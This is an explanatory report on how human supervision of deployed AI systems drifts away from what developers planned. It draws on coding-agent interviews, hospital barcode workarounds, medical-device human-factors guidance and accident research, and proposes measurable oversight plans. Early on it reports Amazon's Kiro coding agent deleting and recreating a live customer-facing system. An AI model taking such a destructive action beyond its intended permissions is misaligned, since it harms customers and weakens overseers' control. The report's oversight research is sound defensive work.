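# Detecting gaps between intended and actual human supervision of deployed AI systems

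## What a gap between planned and actual supervision is

Developers commonly release AI systems assuming that a person will supervise them. They may expect a radiologist to look at the scan before accepting the software's finding, or a programmer to read each command before a coding agent (an AI tool that writes and runs code over many steps) carries it out. In practice, people often approve by habit, widen the system's permissions or skip checks that seem pointless. This gap between planned and actual supervision matters because developers relied partly on the planned supervision when they judged the system safe to release.

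Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had such a case in December 2025. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro change a live system, and that it chose to fix a problem by deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays that reporting, the interruption lasted 13 hours, and the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would for such changes. The system was a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, and GeekWire placed the outage in a single region, in mainland China.

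Amazon denies that AI was to blame. It attributes the outage to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. But Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". So by its own account, the controls in place that day differed from the ones it thought it had.

### The oversight arrangement

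An oversight arrangement is the people, tasks, tools, authority and time that go into supervising an AI system in use. The statement "a human reviews the output" leaves most of these unspecified. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when a risk calls for it, and its effectiveness as how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

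One of their examples is software that marks suspected bleeding on head CT scans. A radiologist or emergency clinician uses the marks to reach a diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for deterioration in the AI. The arrangement also includes the time the hospital allows for review and the way front-line and senior staff communicate. If the hospital cuts the review time, the arrangement is weaker even though everyone keeps the same job title.

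Three parties are involved. The developer makes the system and chooses its interface and default settings. The deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses the system and decides on staffing, training and permissions. The reviewer is the person who supervises it. With coding agents the reviewer is usually also the user, who is trying to get a job done with the tool while guarding against it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on these users, although developers and deployers control most of what would make it workable. In the AWS case Amazon was both developer and deployer, and its own engineers were the reviewers. More often the developer and deployer are separate organisations, and the developer never sees the reviewer at work.

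Planned supervision is the arrangement as the developer described or assumed it. Actual supervision is what the people in charge of the system do. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents on coding tasks, distinguishes, roughly, how well people think they are checking (perceived oversight), what checks they perform (behavioural oversight) and whether those checks work (effective oversight). Participants tested the code and looked over the results, but none of these checks gave them the particular evidence they needed to notice a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a great deal. If the plan had required only that "the programmer tests the code before accepting it", comparing it with what participants did would have shown no gap. The comparison therefore has to cover what a check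 can catch as well as whether somebody performed it.

### Launch gaps, drift and changes in the model

A launch gap is a mismatch between the plan and the work that exists from the first day of use. Oversight drift develops over time, as reviewers who at first followed the plan move away from it.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides some evidence for launch gaps. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them also at Microsoft. They argue that governance frameworks treat oversight as feasible without examining what it looks like. Their participants rarely watched agents in real time, and most never went out of their way to look at an agent's reasoning. The researchers hypothesize that participants had cut the work into small tasks, which the agent finished so quickly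 that a glance, or a review of the result, seemed enough. If so, a plan that relied on live monitoring was wrong about these users from the start. The interviews can't confirm this, because almost all the participants already used agents several times a week and nobody recorded what they did when they began.

Mitchell and colleagues are describing drift when they write that oversight degrades the overseer. People who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention, and over longer periods they lose some of the skill that checking requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, many of them about older kinds of automation, so it gives reason to expect drift but doesn't show how fast it happens with any given product. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review, and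 warns that this can be under way long before any particular failure gets through. A clean incident record is therefore weak evidence that supervision is still working. Finding drift takes repeated measurements, such as approval figures for coding agents followed over months, whereas a developer could in principle find a launch gap with one careful study of the first users.

Neither is the same as a change in the AI model's own performance. Models can become less accurate as the cases they meet change, which engineers call model drift, and a developer can also replace a model with a better or worse one. The quantities are easy to confuse because they have a joint effect on harm. Let *f* be the share of outputs that are faulty and *c* the catch rate, meaning the share of faulty outputs that reviewers stop. The share of all outputs that are faulty and get through is then

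*f* × (1 − *c*).

In a hypothetical case, a model produces 5 faulty outputs in every 100 and reviewers catch 80% of them, so one gets through. Two would get through if the model deteriorated to 10 faulty outputs in 100 and the catch rate stayed at 80%, or if the model stayed the same and the catch rate fell to 60%. A hospital that counted only the harm could not tell which had happened, so it would not know whether to repair the model or change how people review its outputs.

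Suppose the model improves to 2.5 faulty outputs in 100 while the catch rate drops to 60%. One faulty output in 100 still gets through, so the results look the same as before, even though reviewers now miss twice the share of faults they used to. The weakness shows up later, when the model is given cases it handles badly.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers have long described this sort of difference as one between work as imagined and work as done. Work as imagined covers the assumptions, stated or not, about how work should go, while work as done is how people do it, on one occasion or routinely. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to the French ergonomics tradition and a 1955 book by Ombredane and Faverge, *L'analyse du travail*. The distinction became widely used much later through resilience engineering, a school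 of safety research that studies how organisations cope with varying conditions.

Hollnagel also distinguishes between planning your own work and planning work for others. People who plan their own day find out by the afternoon that the plan was wrong, and they adjust. People who plan work for others, at another time and in another place, get little of that feedback and must rely on incomplete and partly outdated information. A developer who writes "the clinician reviews every alert" is in the second position. The developer is also assuming that the ward has enough staff and that alerts arrive at a manageable rate.

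According to Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, the point of having two terms is to compare expected and actual work without insisting that one of them is right. Hollnagel thinks managers in the tradition of Taylor's scientific management were mistaken to treat the plan as correct and departures from it as faults. Conditions keep changing, so he recommends finding out what shapes the work and keeping its variation within acceptable limits, rather than forcing the work to fit the plan or rewriting the plan to fit the work.

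The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues give some support to this. One participant read and approved every line an agent wrote for serious software. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. The second developer would violate a rule that required line-by-line review everywhere, though the choice was a reasonable use of limited attention.

Tolerance for variation in AI supervision needs a limit. If a developer released a system because it expected reviewers to stop most of its errors, a habit that lowers the catch rate weakens that safeguard, even if the habit seems sensible to the reviewer. Hollnagel's advice is a good guide to investigating a gap, but how much variation is acceptable depends on the harm the reviewer was there to prevent.

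### Use error, abnormal use and who must fix the problem

Medical device makers have had to make that distinction in practice, and they have a fixed vocabulary for it. In the United States, much of it comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. FDA's current guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (August 2026), revises its 2016 guidance. "Human factors" here means designing for what people can and will do. The consultancy Research Collective says the revision changes several definitions but leaves the central framework intact.

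The starting point is the intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers the device. US regulations define it as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling, and regulators can infer that intent from the maker's statements, the product's design or the way it is distributed. Software may be intended to put urgent scans at the front of a queue but not to diagnose them. The FDA has warned users of stroke-triage software about confusing these two uses.

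FDA's 2016 edition defines a critical task as one that could cause serious harm to the patient or user if someone performs it incorrectly or not at all. Harm includes compromised medical care. The edition also defines a use error as an action or lack of action that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result that the user did not expect, that device failure alone did not cause, and that did or could cause harm. This definition does not mention blame. It includes omissions, which matters for supervision because the typical failure there is that somebody did not look.

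Abnormal use is the category that changed in 2026. The older definition covered intentional acts that reflect violative or reckless use or sabotage. According to Research Collective, the new one covers only conscious, deliberate acts or omissions that both violate normal use and are beyond any further reasonable means of controlling the risk through the user interface. A deliberate shortcut that a better interface could reasonably have prevented is therefore not abnormal use, and the manufacturer still has to address it.

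The AWS outage shows why the distinction between use error and abnormal use matters. FDA's guidance does not cover coding tools, and the harm was a limited interruption, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose an engineer knowingly let Kiro work unattended on a live system, with permissions that allowed deletion. Although that was deliberate, the developer could still make the tool require a separate confirmation before deleting anything live, whatever its permission settings. If that is reasonable to build, the episode is a use error and the developer has a design problem to fix. Now suppose the tool did require a second person's approval, and the engineer gave it using a colleague's stolen password. The developer could reasonably add little to the interface that would stop this. It is abnormal use, and it is mainly up to the employer to respond by disciplining the engineer and tightening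 control of credentials.

Amazon's phrase "user error" does not distinguish between the two. But after the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the individual needed correcting. The remedy was a control for the deployer to implement rather than a change to Kiro's interface. Where developer and deployer are separate companies, they could argue for a long time about which of them was responsible for providing it.

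"Reasonable" is a matter of judgement, and a developer has an interest in interpreting it narrowly. The FDA limits this by counting inappropriate habits as use-related hazards if the manufacturer anticipated them and could have guarded against them but did not. By that standard, a developer that knows people click through approval requests would struggle to treat this as the customer's misconduct.

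### The medical-device cycle

Device makers needed all this because a device can work exactly as specified and still injure someone. The hazards that engineers traditionally analysed, such as heat, electric current and moving parts, generally come from a component failing, and tests on the device alone can find them. An infusion pump would pass those tests if it delivered exactly the dose a nurse entered, even if a confusing screen had led the nurse to enter the wrong dose. FDA notes that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and that many use errors can be found only by simulating the device's use and observing it. It therefore tells manufacturers to give more weight to the severity of the possible harm than to its estimated likelihood.

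The resulting process is a cycle. The manufacturer begins with a use-related risk analysis, a table for which FDA has a standard format. Each row covers one user task and lists the possible use errors, the harm they could cause, the measures that control the risk and how those measures are tested. The manufacturer then changes the design to remove or reduce the hazards and runs a human factors validation, in which representative users carry out the critical tasks with the final design under realistic conditions. After release, it watches complaints, injury reports and other signs of trouble, corrects the product when they point to a problem with use, and applies what it learns in the next round. As humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* explains, new recalls or complaints that investigators trace to use error weigh in favour of fresh validation data when a manufacturer next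 applies to market a device of that type.

One feature of the cycle fits AI badly. At a July 2026 town hall on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that replacing an infusion pump's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen calls for a full human factors report with a new validation study. Improving the detection algorithm in software that finds gastrointestinal lesions, without changing the interface, calls for only a conclusion and a high-level summary. These categories govern what a company submits, and it must still manage risk internally. But a modification falls into the lighter category if the users, uses, setting, interface, training and labelling stay the same, and a reviewer's behaviour can change even then. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that people lose the ability to engage with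 systems that seldom need them to intervene. A more accurate algorithm needs intervention less often, so an AI developer that borrows the device cycle would have reason to test its reviewers again after a model update, even if the interface looks the same.

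## Why supervision changes after deployment

A more accurate model can weaken supervision even when the interface stays the same. So can changes in the number of prompts reviewers get, the length of the queue, the state of their equipment and what their managers reward. These causes often act together, but each starts differently and leaves different evidence, which helps in working out why a catch rate has fallen.

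### Repeated prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps arriving without consequence. It starts when almost every prompt turns out to need no action. The reviewer learns that the right answer is "approve" and, after enough repetitions, gives it on recognising the prompt, before reading it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), a paper on how industrial accidents develop, describes a general pattern in which people doing familiar work stop analysing each situation and take in only the information they need to choose between the options they know. A reviewer who always chooses the same option therefore needs very little information from each prompt.

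Hospital barcode systems show how one-sided a reviewer's experience can be. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's label, and the software raises an alert if either fails to match the order. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) examined these systems in five American hospitals. Four of the hospitals had a month's log of overrides, in which a nurse recorded giving a drug without a confirming scan. Nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of drugs and 4.2% of patient identifications, mostly for mundane reasons. Of 31,772 drug overrides, 24,620 were scanning failures with no stated cause and another 5,062 involved missing or unreadable barcodes.

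Over a later twelve months, the same four hospitals logged 23,828 alerts that apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, or about 2,000 a month. In the month studied, nurses overrode the system roughly 37,800 times, about 19 times for every mistake it may have stopped. The ratio is rough because the periods differ and not every override followed an alert. Still, a nurse who had come to treat alerts as equipment trouble would usually have been right. The scanners also beeped for most completed functions, and nurses could confuse the beep for a wrong scan with that for a good one, or ignore both.

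Habituation should appear in an approval log as decision times that get shorter and more alike. Skilled reviewers can also be fast, but they would still slow down for an unusual request, whereas a habituated reviewer spends no longer on a command that deletes a database than on one that lists its contents.

### Rare faults

Even a reviewer who reads everything may catch a smaller share of faults when faults become rarer. This can start with an improvement in the model. Faulty outputs seldom give themselves away completely, so the reviewer has to decide how suspicious something must look before stopping it, and the sensible threshold depends on how common faults are. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions, puts it as a rule. Stop an output if the evidence is more likely to come from a faulty output than from a sound one by a factor of at least

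((1 − *f*) / *f*) × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed fault),

where *f* is, as before, the share of faulty outputs. As *f* falls, the factor rises, and the reviewer needs stronger evidence before stepping in.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer considers a missed fault ten times as bad as a needless stop. Suspiciousness follows a bell curve, and faulty outputs look two standard deviations more suspicious than sound ones on average. If 5 in 100 outputs are faulty, a reviewer following the rule catches about 75% of the faulty ones. If a new model produces only 1 faulty output in 100, a reviewer following the same rule catches about 44%.

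The new model is still an improvement overall, since the faults that get through drop from about 12 to about 6 in every 1,000 outputs. But a developer who assumed the catch rate would stay at 75% would have expected between 2 and 3. If the new model was later given a run of difficult cases and its fault rate went back to 5 in 100, about 28 faults in every 1,000 outputs would get through until the reviewer noticed and became more suspicious again.

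The reviewers in this example are diligent and attentive. Real reviewers get bored and search less thoroughly, and they detect less as a session goes on, so the theoretical figures may overstate how much they catch. The sign of weaker supervision is an approval rate that rises by more than the model's improvement explains. In the example, it rises from about 87% to 98%, although the share of faulty outputs fell by only four percentage points. Anyone who looked at the approval rate alone could easily attribute the whole increase to the better model.

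### Trust built on experience

Reviewers trust a system more after a run of good results, and up to a point this is justified. If a reviewer checks 100 outputs and finds no faults, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3%. But this assumes the checks would catch every fault. If they catch only 60% of faults, the true rate could be as high as 5%, because the reviewer counts outputs with missed faults as successes.

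As trust grows, people tend to replace a direct check with a cheaper one. In the interviews that Dhanorkar and colleagues held with 17 developers in July and August 2025, four such rules of thumb came up for reviewing finished work:

- Participants treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One put it this way: "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One imagined treating the code as a "complete black box", provided that people had made sure the tests captured everything the product needed.
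- They skimmed summaries, diagrams and lists of changes, expecting problems to stand out.
- They deferred to the agent in areas they did not know, such as an unfamiliar code library. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when both produced similar results.

Each of these shortcuts works only under a condition that the reviewer has stopped checking. Reading the plan is enough only if the agent followed it, and tests are enough only if they cover what matters. Agreement between two agents means less if both tend to make the same mistakes.

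Not every participant supervised less with experience. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave agents entirely alone, after the agents lost track of earlier design decisions and produced an inconsistent project. This developer had also found it impossible to watch every step at speed, and had switched to writing detailed specifications for the agent to follow. A maker of coding agents that measured only how often users interrupt a running agent would record a decline in this person's supervision and miss the added planning.

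These findings may not generalize, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and asked for heavy users, mostly in well-resourced companies. The interviews are one-time self-reports and can't show how common each habit is or how many faults it lets through. The researchers expect less experienced people to find supervision harder, which is plausible, but they did not interview any.

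Growing trust is visible in how people change what they look at before approving. They open the plan or the test results but not the changed files. They may also widen permissions, and in usage logs, people turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience.

### Workload and production targets

A deployer can cause the same shortcuts without any change in the reviewer's trust, by adding outputs to the queue, taking reviewers away or setting a target for finished work. Reviewers then usually spend less time on each item. Participants in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues mentioned the volume of code that agents produce, and one pointed out that every correction means reviewing the code again, because the agent may have changed other parts too. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an analysis in The BMJ, makes a similar complaint about medicine, where clinicians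 who are already at the limits of their time and attention have to oversee AI. In its opening example, a doctor who overrules an AI warning about a thyroid nodule has to document and justify the decision, and risks liability if the warning was right. Agreeing with the warning takes less work, even when it leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

The best-known case of very fast sign-off comes from health insurance. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims whose test did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the reviews denied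 nobody care because they took place after treatment, and it has described the software as simple sorting technology rather than AI.

Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, whatever the software was. But the figure doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. It is also weak evidence of drift, because a process built around signing in batches may have worked this way from its first day, which would make it a launch gap.

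Comparing review time with queue length can distinguish the effects of workload from those of habituation. If workload is the cause of fast reviews, time per item should fall when the queue is long and recover when it shortens, whereas habituated reviewers stay fast even when the queue is short.

### Workarounds for obstructive tools

Sometimes the check gets in the way of the work. Between 2003 and 2006, Koppel and colleagues studied what nurses did when this happened. They carried out 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed 29, attended hospital meetings and analysed the override logs. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes.

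Many of the causes were physical. Carts did not fit through doorways, batteries died, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them. Nurses responded by attaching copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, clipboards, supply cabinets or their own belts, where they could scan them without going to the bedside. Others scanned one tablet several times instead of scanning each, or muted the alarms to avoid waking patients.

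Slow or difficult scanning contributed to 14 of the 15 workarounds, and organisational problems such as staffing, stock and training contributed to all of them. Most causes contributed to several workarounds, so if a hospital had fixed the wristbands, its nurses would still have skipped scans because of the carts.

A workaround can be almost invisible in the records. An override leaves an entry with a stated reason, but when a nurse scans a copied barcode on a doorjamb, the entry looks like a proper bedside check even though the scan no longer protects against treating the wrong patient. The same could happen with an AI system that makes reviewers tick a box or type a justification before approving, if they paste in a stock phrase. Investigators might find that phrase repeated word for word across hundreds of approvals, but somebody had to visit the ward to find the copied barcodes.

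Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm to patients, could not say which workarounds caused the most errors, and warned that the override figures do not show how often each workaround occurred. Nurses also knew that researchers were watching them, which would tend to make them follow the rules more closely. The problem seems to have persisted. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a newer observational study by Mulac and colleagues, which found that problems with barcode checks were still widespread.

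### Loss of the skill needed to judge outputs

Reviewers may lose skill when the AI takes over the work that kept them in practice, and a reviewer who cannot do the task unaided has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer. The loss of skill can go unnoticed for as long as the AI performs well.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. At the end of 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a bowel examination. A trial already under way switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100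 at each clinic after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to adjust.

The study's main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

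Several features of the study make "deskilling" an uncertain explanation. Poland suspended its national bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that this extra workload could have affected the result. Examinations that used the software in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier unaided rate, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A decline in doctors' skill, partly offset by the software, could explain this pattern, but so could a busier period that lowered detection for everyone. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination also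 hardly changed.

The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with this much experience would not have changed much in skill over a few months for unrelated reasons, but the same argument also makes it hard to believe that they lost skill to the software so quickly. A change in attention seems more likely. The researchers suggest that people who get used to such support become less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI. The cause matters for the remedy, because inattention might be reversed within days while a lost skill needs retraining. However, the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats results from Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign for the same type of software.

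The Polish doctors were working without the AI rather than checking it, so these findings do not measure supervision directly. The findings are still relevant to the judgement doctors would need if they had to overrule the AI. Lost skill would show most clearly as a decline on cases that reviewers handle without the AI, which a deployer can see only if reviewers continue to handle some cases that way.

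Programmers face a related problem even when their general ability hasn't declined. Several participants told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood agent-written code only superficially because they had not written it. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Developers can gradually lose familiarity with a program in this way over a single project.

### Extension to new purposes

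When people find new uses for a system that works, they may keep the supervision that suited the old use. Makers of the barcode systems designed them for a nurse at a bedside, but in many hospitals physicians also came to use them to look up which drugs a patient had received. Koppel and colleagues found that some physicians had no training or login for the system and so did not routinely review the record. They could miss that a nurse had withheld a drug, or fail to stop one that the patient no longer needed.

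People can extend general-purpose AI to new uses just by writing a new prompt. One participant in the developer interviews released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This satisfies a plan that requires line-by-line review, but the developer admitted they were not qualified to judge Go code. Prototypes carry a similar risk. If an agent writes code for a demonstration unwatched and a colleague later builds a product on it, that code enters service without the review that the product's other code received.

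When a system is used beyond its original description, the evidence is more in its inputs and users than in reviewers' behaviour. A deployer can look for languages, document types, patient groups or job roles that the description does not mention. Approval times and rates may stay the same.

### Rasmussen's boundary and Snook's practical drift

Many of these causes push in the same direction, and Rasmussen offers an explanation. He describes work as bounded by three limits: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Within these limits, people have many ways to do the job, and they keep trying variations. Management pushes them towards lower cost, and they discover which methods take less effort. Both pressures move them towards the safety limit.

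People may get no warning as they approach the limit of safe operation. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, and somebody who breaches one of them sees no effect while the others hold. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People in separate departments had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetables. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could see how the decisions combined. An ordinary variation in somebody's work was then enough to set off the accident.

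Applied to AI, this account predicts that supervision will keep weakening as long as the pressure lasts, and that reminders to be careful will help only while somebody keeps repeating them. It also predicts that people will use up added safety margins. For example, if a company requires a second approver, both approvers may check less because each relies on the other. In one case from the barcode study, the second nurse required for high-risk drugs confirmed them without looking.

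Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, developed the idea of practical drift to explain how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Princeton University Press, which published his book *Friendly Fire*, gives his definition as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) explains how drift happens. People who write procedures often plan for the worst case, when everything depends on precise coordination. On most days there is slack, so the procedure looks excessive and people skip parts of it. When nothing goes wrong, the shortened version becomes normal, and the next departure is only a small step from there. The danger comes when a situation does need close coordination, and each group follows its own local practice while expecting the others to follow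 the written procedure.

If Rasmussen's account is right, drift should be worst in teams under the most pressure to save time or money. Under Snook's account, a team with a light workload can drift just as far, and the gap may stay hidden until a rare emergency. A bank worried about both kinds of drift would examine its busiest reviewers and also rehearse an unusual failure with its least busy ones.

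Neither account predicts how fast drift will happen or how far it will go. Both draw heavily on accidents. As Dekker points out, work that ends safely can contain just as many departures from procedure as work that ends in disaster. Finding departures after an accident therefore doesn't show that they caused it.

### When a departure is sensible

Reviewers may have good reason to depart from the plan. Dekker shares Hollnagel's view that no plan can foresee every circumstance, and adds cases in which people had to depart from the rules to get the work done. Aircraft mechanics often lack the right parts, tools or time, and they keep planes flying through informal methods that their supervisors value but don't acknowledge. Following the rules can also be dangerous. When smoke appeared on an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, the captain insisted on working through the checklists and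 delayed a decision on dumping fuel for a quick landing. The aircraft crashed, killing all 229 people aboard. Dekker doesn't claim that improvising would have saved them, since the crew could not know how bad the fire was. He argues that people can fail by sticking to a procedure or by adapting it badly, and that stricter enforcement makes the first failure more likely.

The studies of barcodes and coding agents partly support this. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds and thought some workarounds might be neutral or even good for patients, such as giving an urgent drug without stopping to scan it. Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed among themselves about whether their participants' rules of thumb were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, but settled on calling them "necessary adaptations".

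The objection is right about blame and about where to look for causes, but it is a weaker defence of the adaptations when the work is checking. Skilled adaptation depends on feedback, and supervision provides very little of it. A mechanic who improvises a repair often finds out whether the part works, whereas a reviewer who skips a check usually learns nothing, because most outputs are sound and the faulty ones may harm somebody else months later. The reviewer also saves time by skipping the check, while the patient or customer bears most of the risk.

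When experienced people settle on a shortcut, that is good evidence that the plan was inconvenient, but not that the shortcut is safe. Dividing a job into small pieces that are easy to review may catch more faults than the original plan did. But nurses who scan a copy of a patient's wristband stuck to the doorjamb cannot catch the error that the wristband was there to prevent. Dekker, like Hollnagel, would have an organisation understand why people depart from a plan before telling them to comply. In the nurses' case, that would have meant starting with the carts that did not fit into the rooms.

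## Writing down the planned supervision in measurable terms

If a supervision plan permits almost anything, nobody can detect departures from it. "A human reviews the output" describes both a nurse who checks every AI-drafted reply against the patient's record and one who glances at the first line before pressing send. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients and submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Because a physician had reviewed every draft, even the faulty replies sent unedited would have met the requirement that a human review the output.

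A vague instruction also leaves reviewers to decide for themselves what the job involves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the grades, but not how to do it. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Other approaches included concentrating on borderline cases, looking for points the AI had wrongly awarded, and picking out the answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. All of these approaches are human review, but each would catch different errors. One of the main things participants wanted was a clear account of their role and tasks.

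The usual labels for human supervision don't help much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the standard three: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These labels specify when a person acts but not how carefully, so a careful nurse and a careless one can both be "in the loop."

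### A clinic that drafts replies with AI

Consider a hypothetical clinic whose AI drafts replies to patients' messages. A nurse must read and approve each draft before it goes out. The plan is for 120 drafts a shift and 60 seconds per draft, and a pilot found that 5% of drafts were faulty. This is already much better than "a human reviews the output", but a usable description needs more:

- **Who supervises, and with what training.** Registered nurses who have practised on examples of faulty drafts.
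- **Which tasks.** The nurse compares the draft with the patient's message and, for prescriptions and test results, with the record.
- **What they see.** The message, the draft and the record, on one screen.
- **How long they have.** Two hours a shift with no other duties, and not at the end of a night shift.
- **What they may stop.** The nurse can correct a draft, reject it or pass it to a doctor, and can switch off drafting if the faults keep coming.
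- **Who watches them.** A senior nurse looks at the figures every week.

The point about night shifts comes from a set of conditions for effective oversight that Faas and colleagues take from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (which exhausted people lack), and the motivation to do the job properly. Job descriptions tend to cover only the first two.

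The clinic also has to define "faulty", or it can't compare later figures with the pilot's 5%. Here, a draft is faulty if it contains or omits something that could harm or mislead the patient. Published figures vary widely with the definition. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation using messages from 100 invented cancer patients, in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Yet *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. If the clinic counted any edit as a fault, its fault rate might be close to 100%.

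The number of drafts should be estimated with the same care. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, where the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. At that ratio, a clinic that estimated its workload from the number of replies it normally sends would underestimate it by a factor of five.

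### The Dagstuhl framework

The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, provides the fullest set of headings for such a description. They define oversight as "deliberate", meaning that an organisation explicitly assigns people to it and trains them, and as tied to the use of an AI system "for a specific task". They also distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the combination outperforms either alone. The clinic's plan relies on detecting errors, so the nurses' catch rate is the most important figure.

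The framework has two layers. The task layer covers the task, the AI system, the people using it and the organisation's rules. The oversight layer covers the supervision of that work, with its own task, people, organisation and, optionally, supporting technology. One person can have a role in both. The clinic's nurse is doing the task when answering a patient and overseeing the AI when rejecting a draft. So you can't tell from a rota that lists only "patient messages, two hours" how much of that time is for checking.

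Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three levels:

- At the *real-time* level, a person can stop or correct a single output before it does harm. In the clinic this is the nurse.
- At the *systemic* level, people look for patterns across many outputs and change the AI, the task or the staffing. A senior nurse might notice that drafts about repeat prescriptions keep leaving out the dose, and report it to the developer.
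- At the *compliance* level, somebody checks that the clinic and the developer are meeting their legal and contractual obligations, which in the European Union include human oversight of high-risk systems.

Their documentation template covers the contents of both layers and, for each level, what people monitor and how often, how they assess risk, how they decide and how they intervene. The researchers filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the reading of head scans. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

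That is useful to find on paper, but the test was limited because team members completed the templates themselves and did not measure whether anyone supervised better as a result. The completed hiring template also shows how much a writer can leave unspecified. It mentions a large number of applicants and limited time to check them but gives no figure for either, and tells overseers to intervene at their own discretion. A company could fill in every heading this way and still have nothing to compare with its logs.

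### FDA's users, environments and interface

Medical device makers start from a shorter list. In the 2016 edition of its guidance, FDA asks them to document the users' abilities, experience and expected training, along with the use environment and the user interface. The environment includes poor lighting, noise, clutter and several similar devices in one room. The interface is everything the user sees, hears or handles, including alarms, instructions and training materials. According to Research Collective, the August 2026 revision adds a definition of "use environment".

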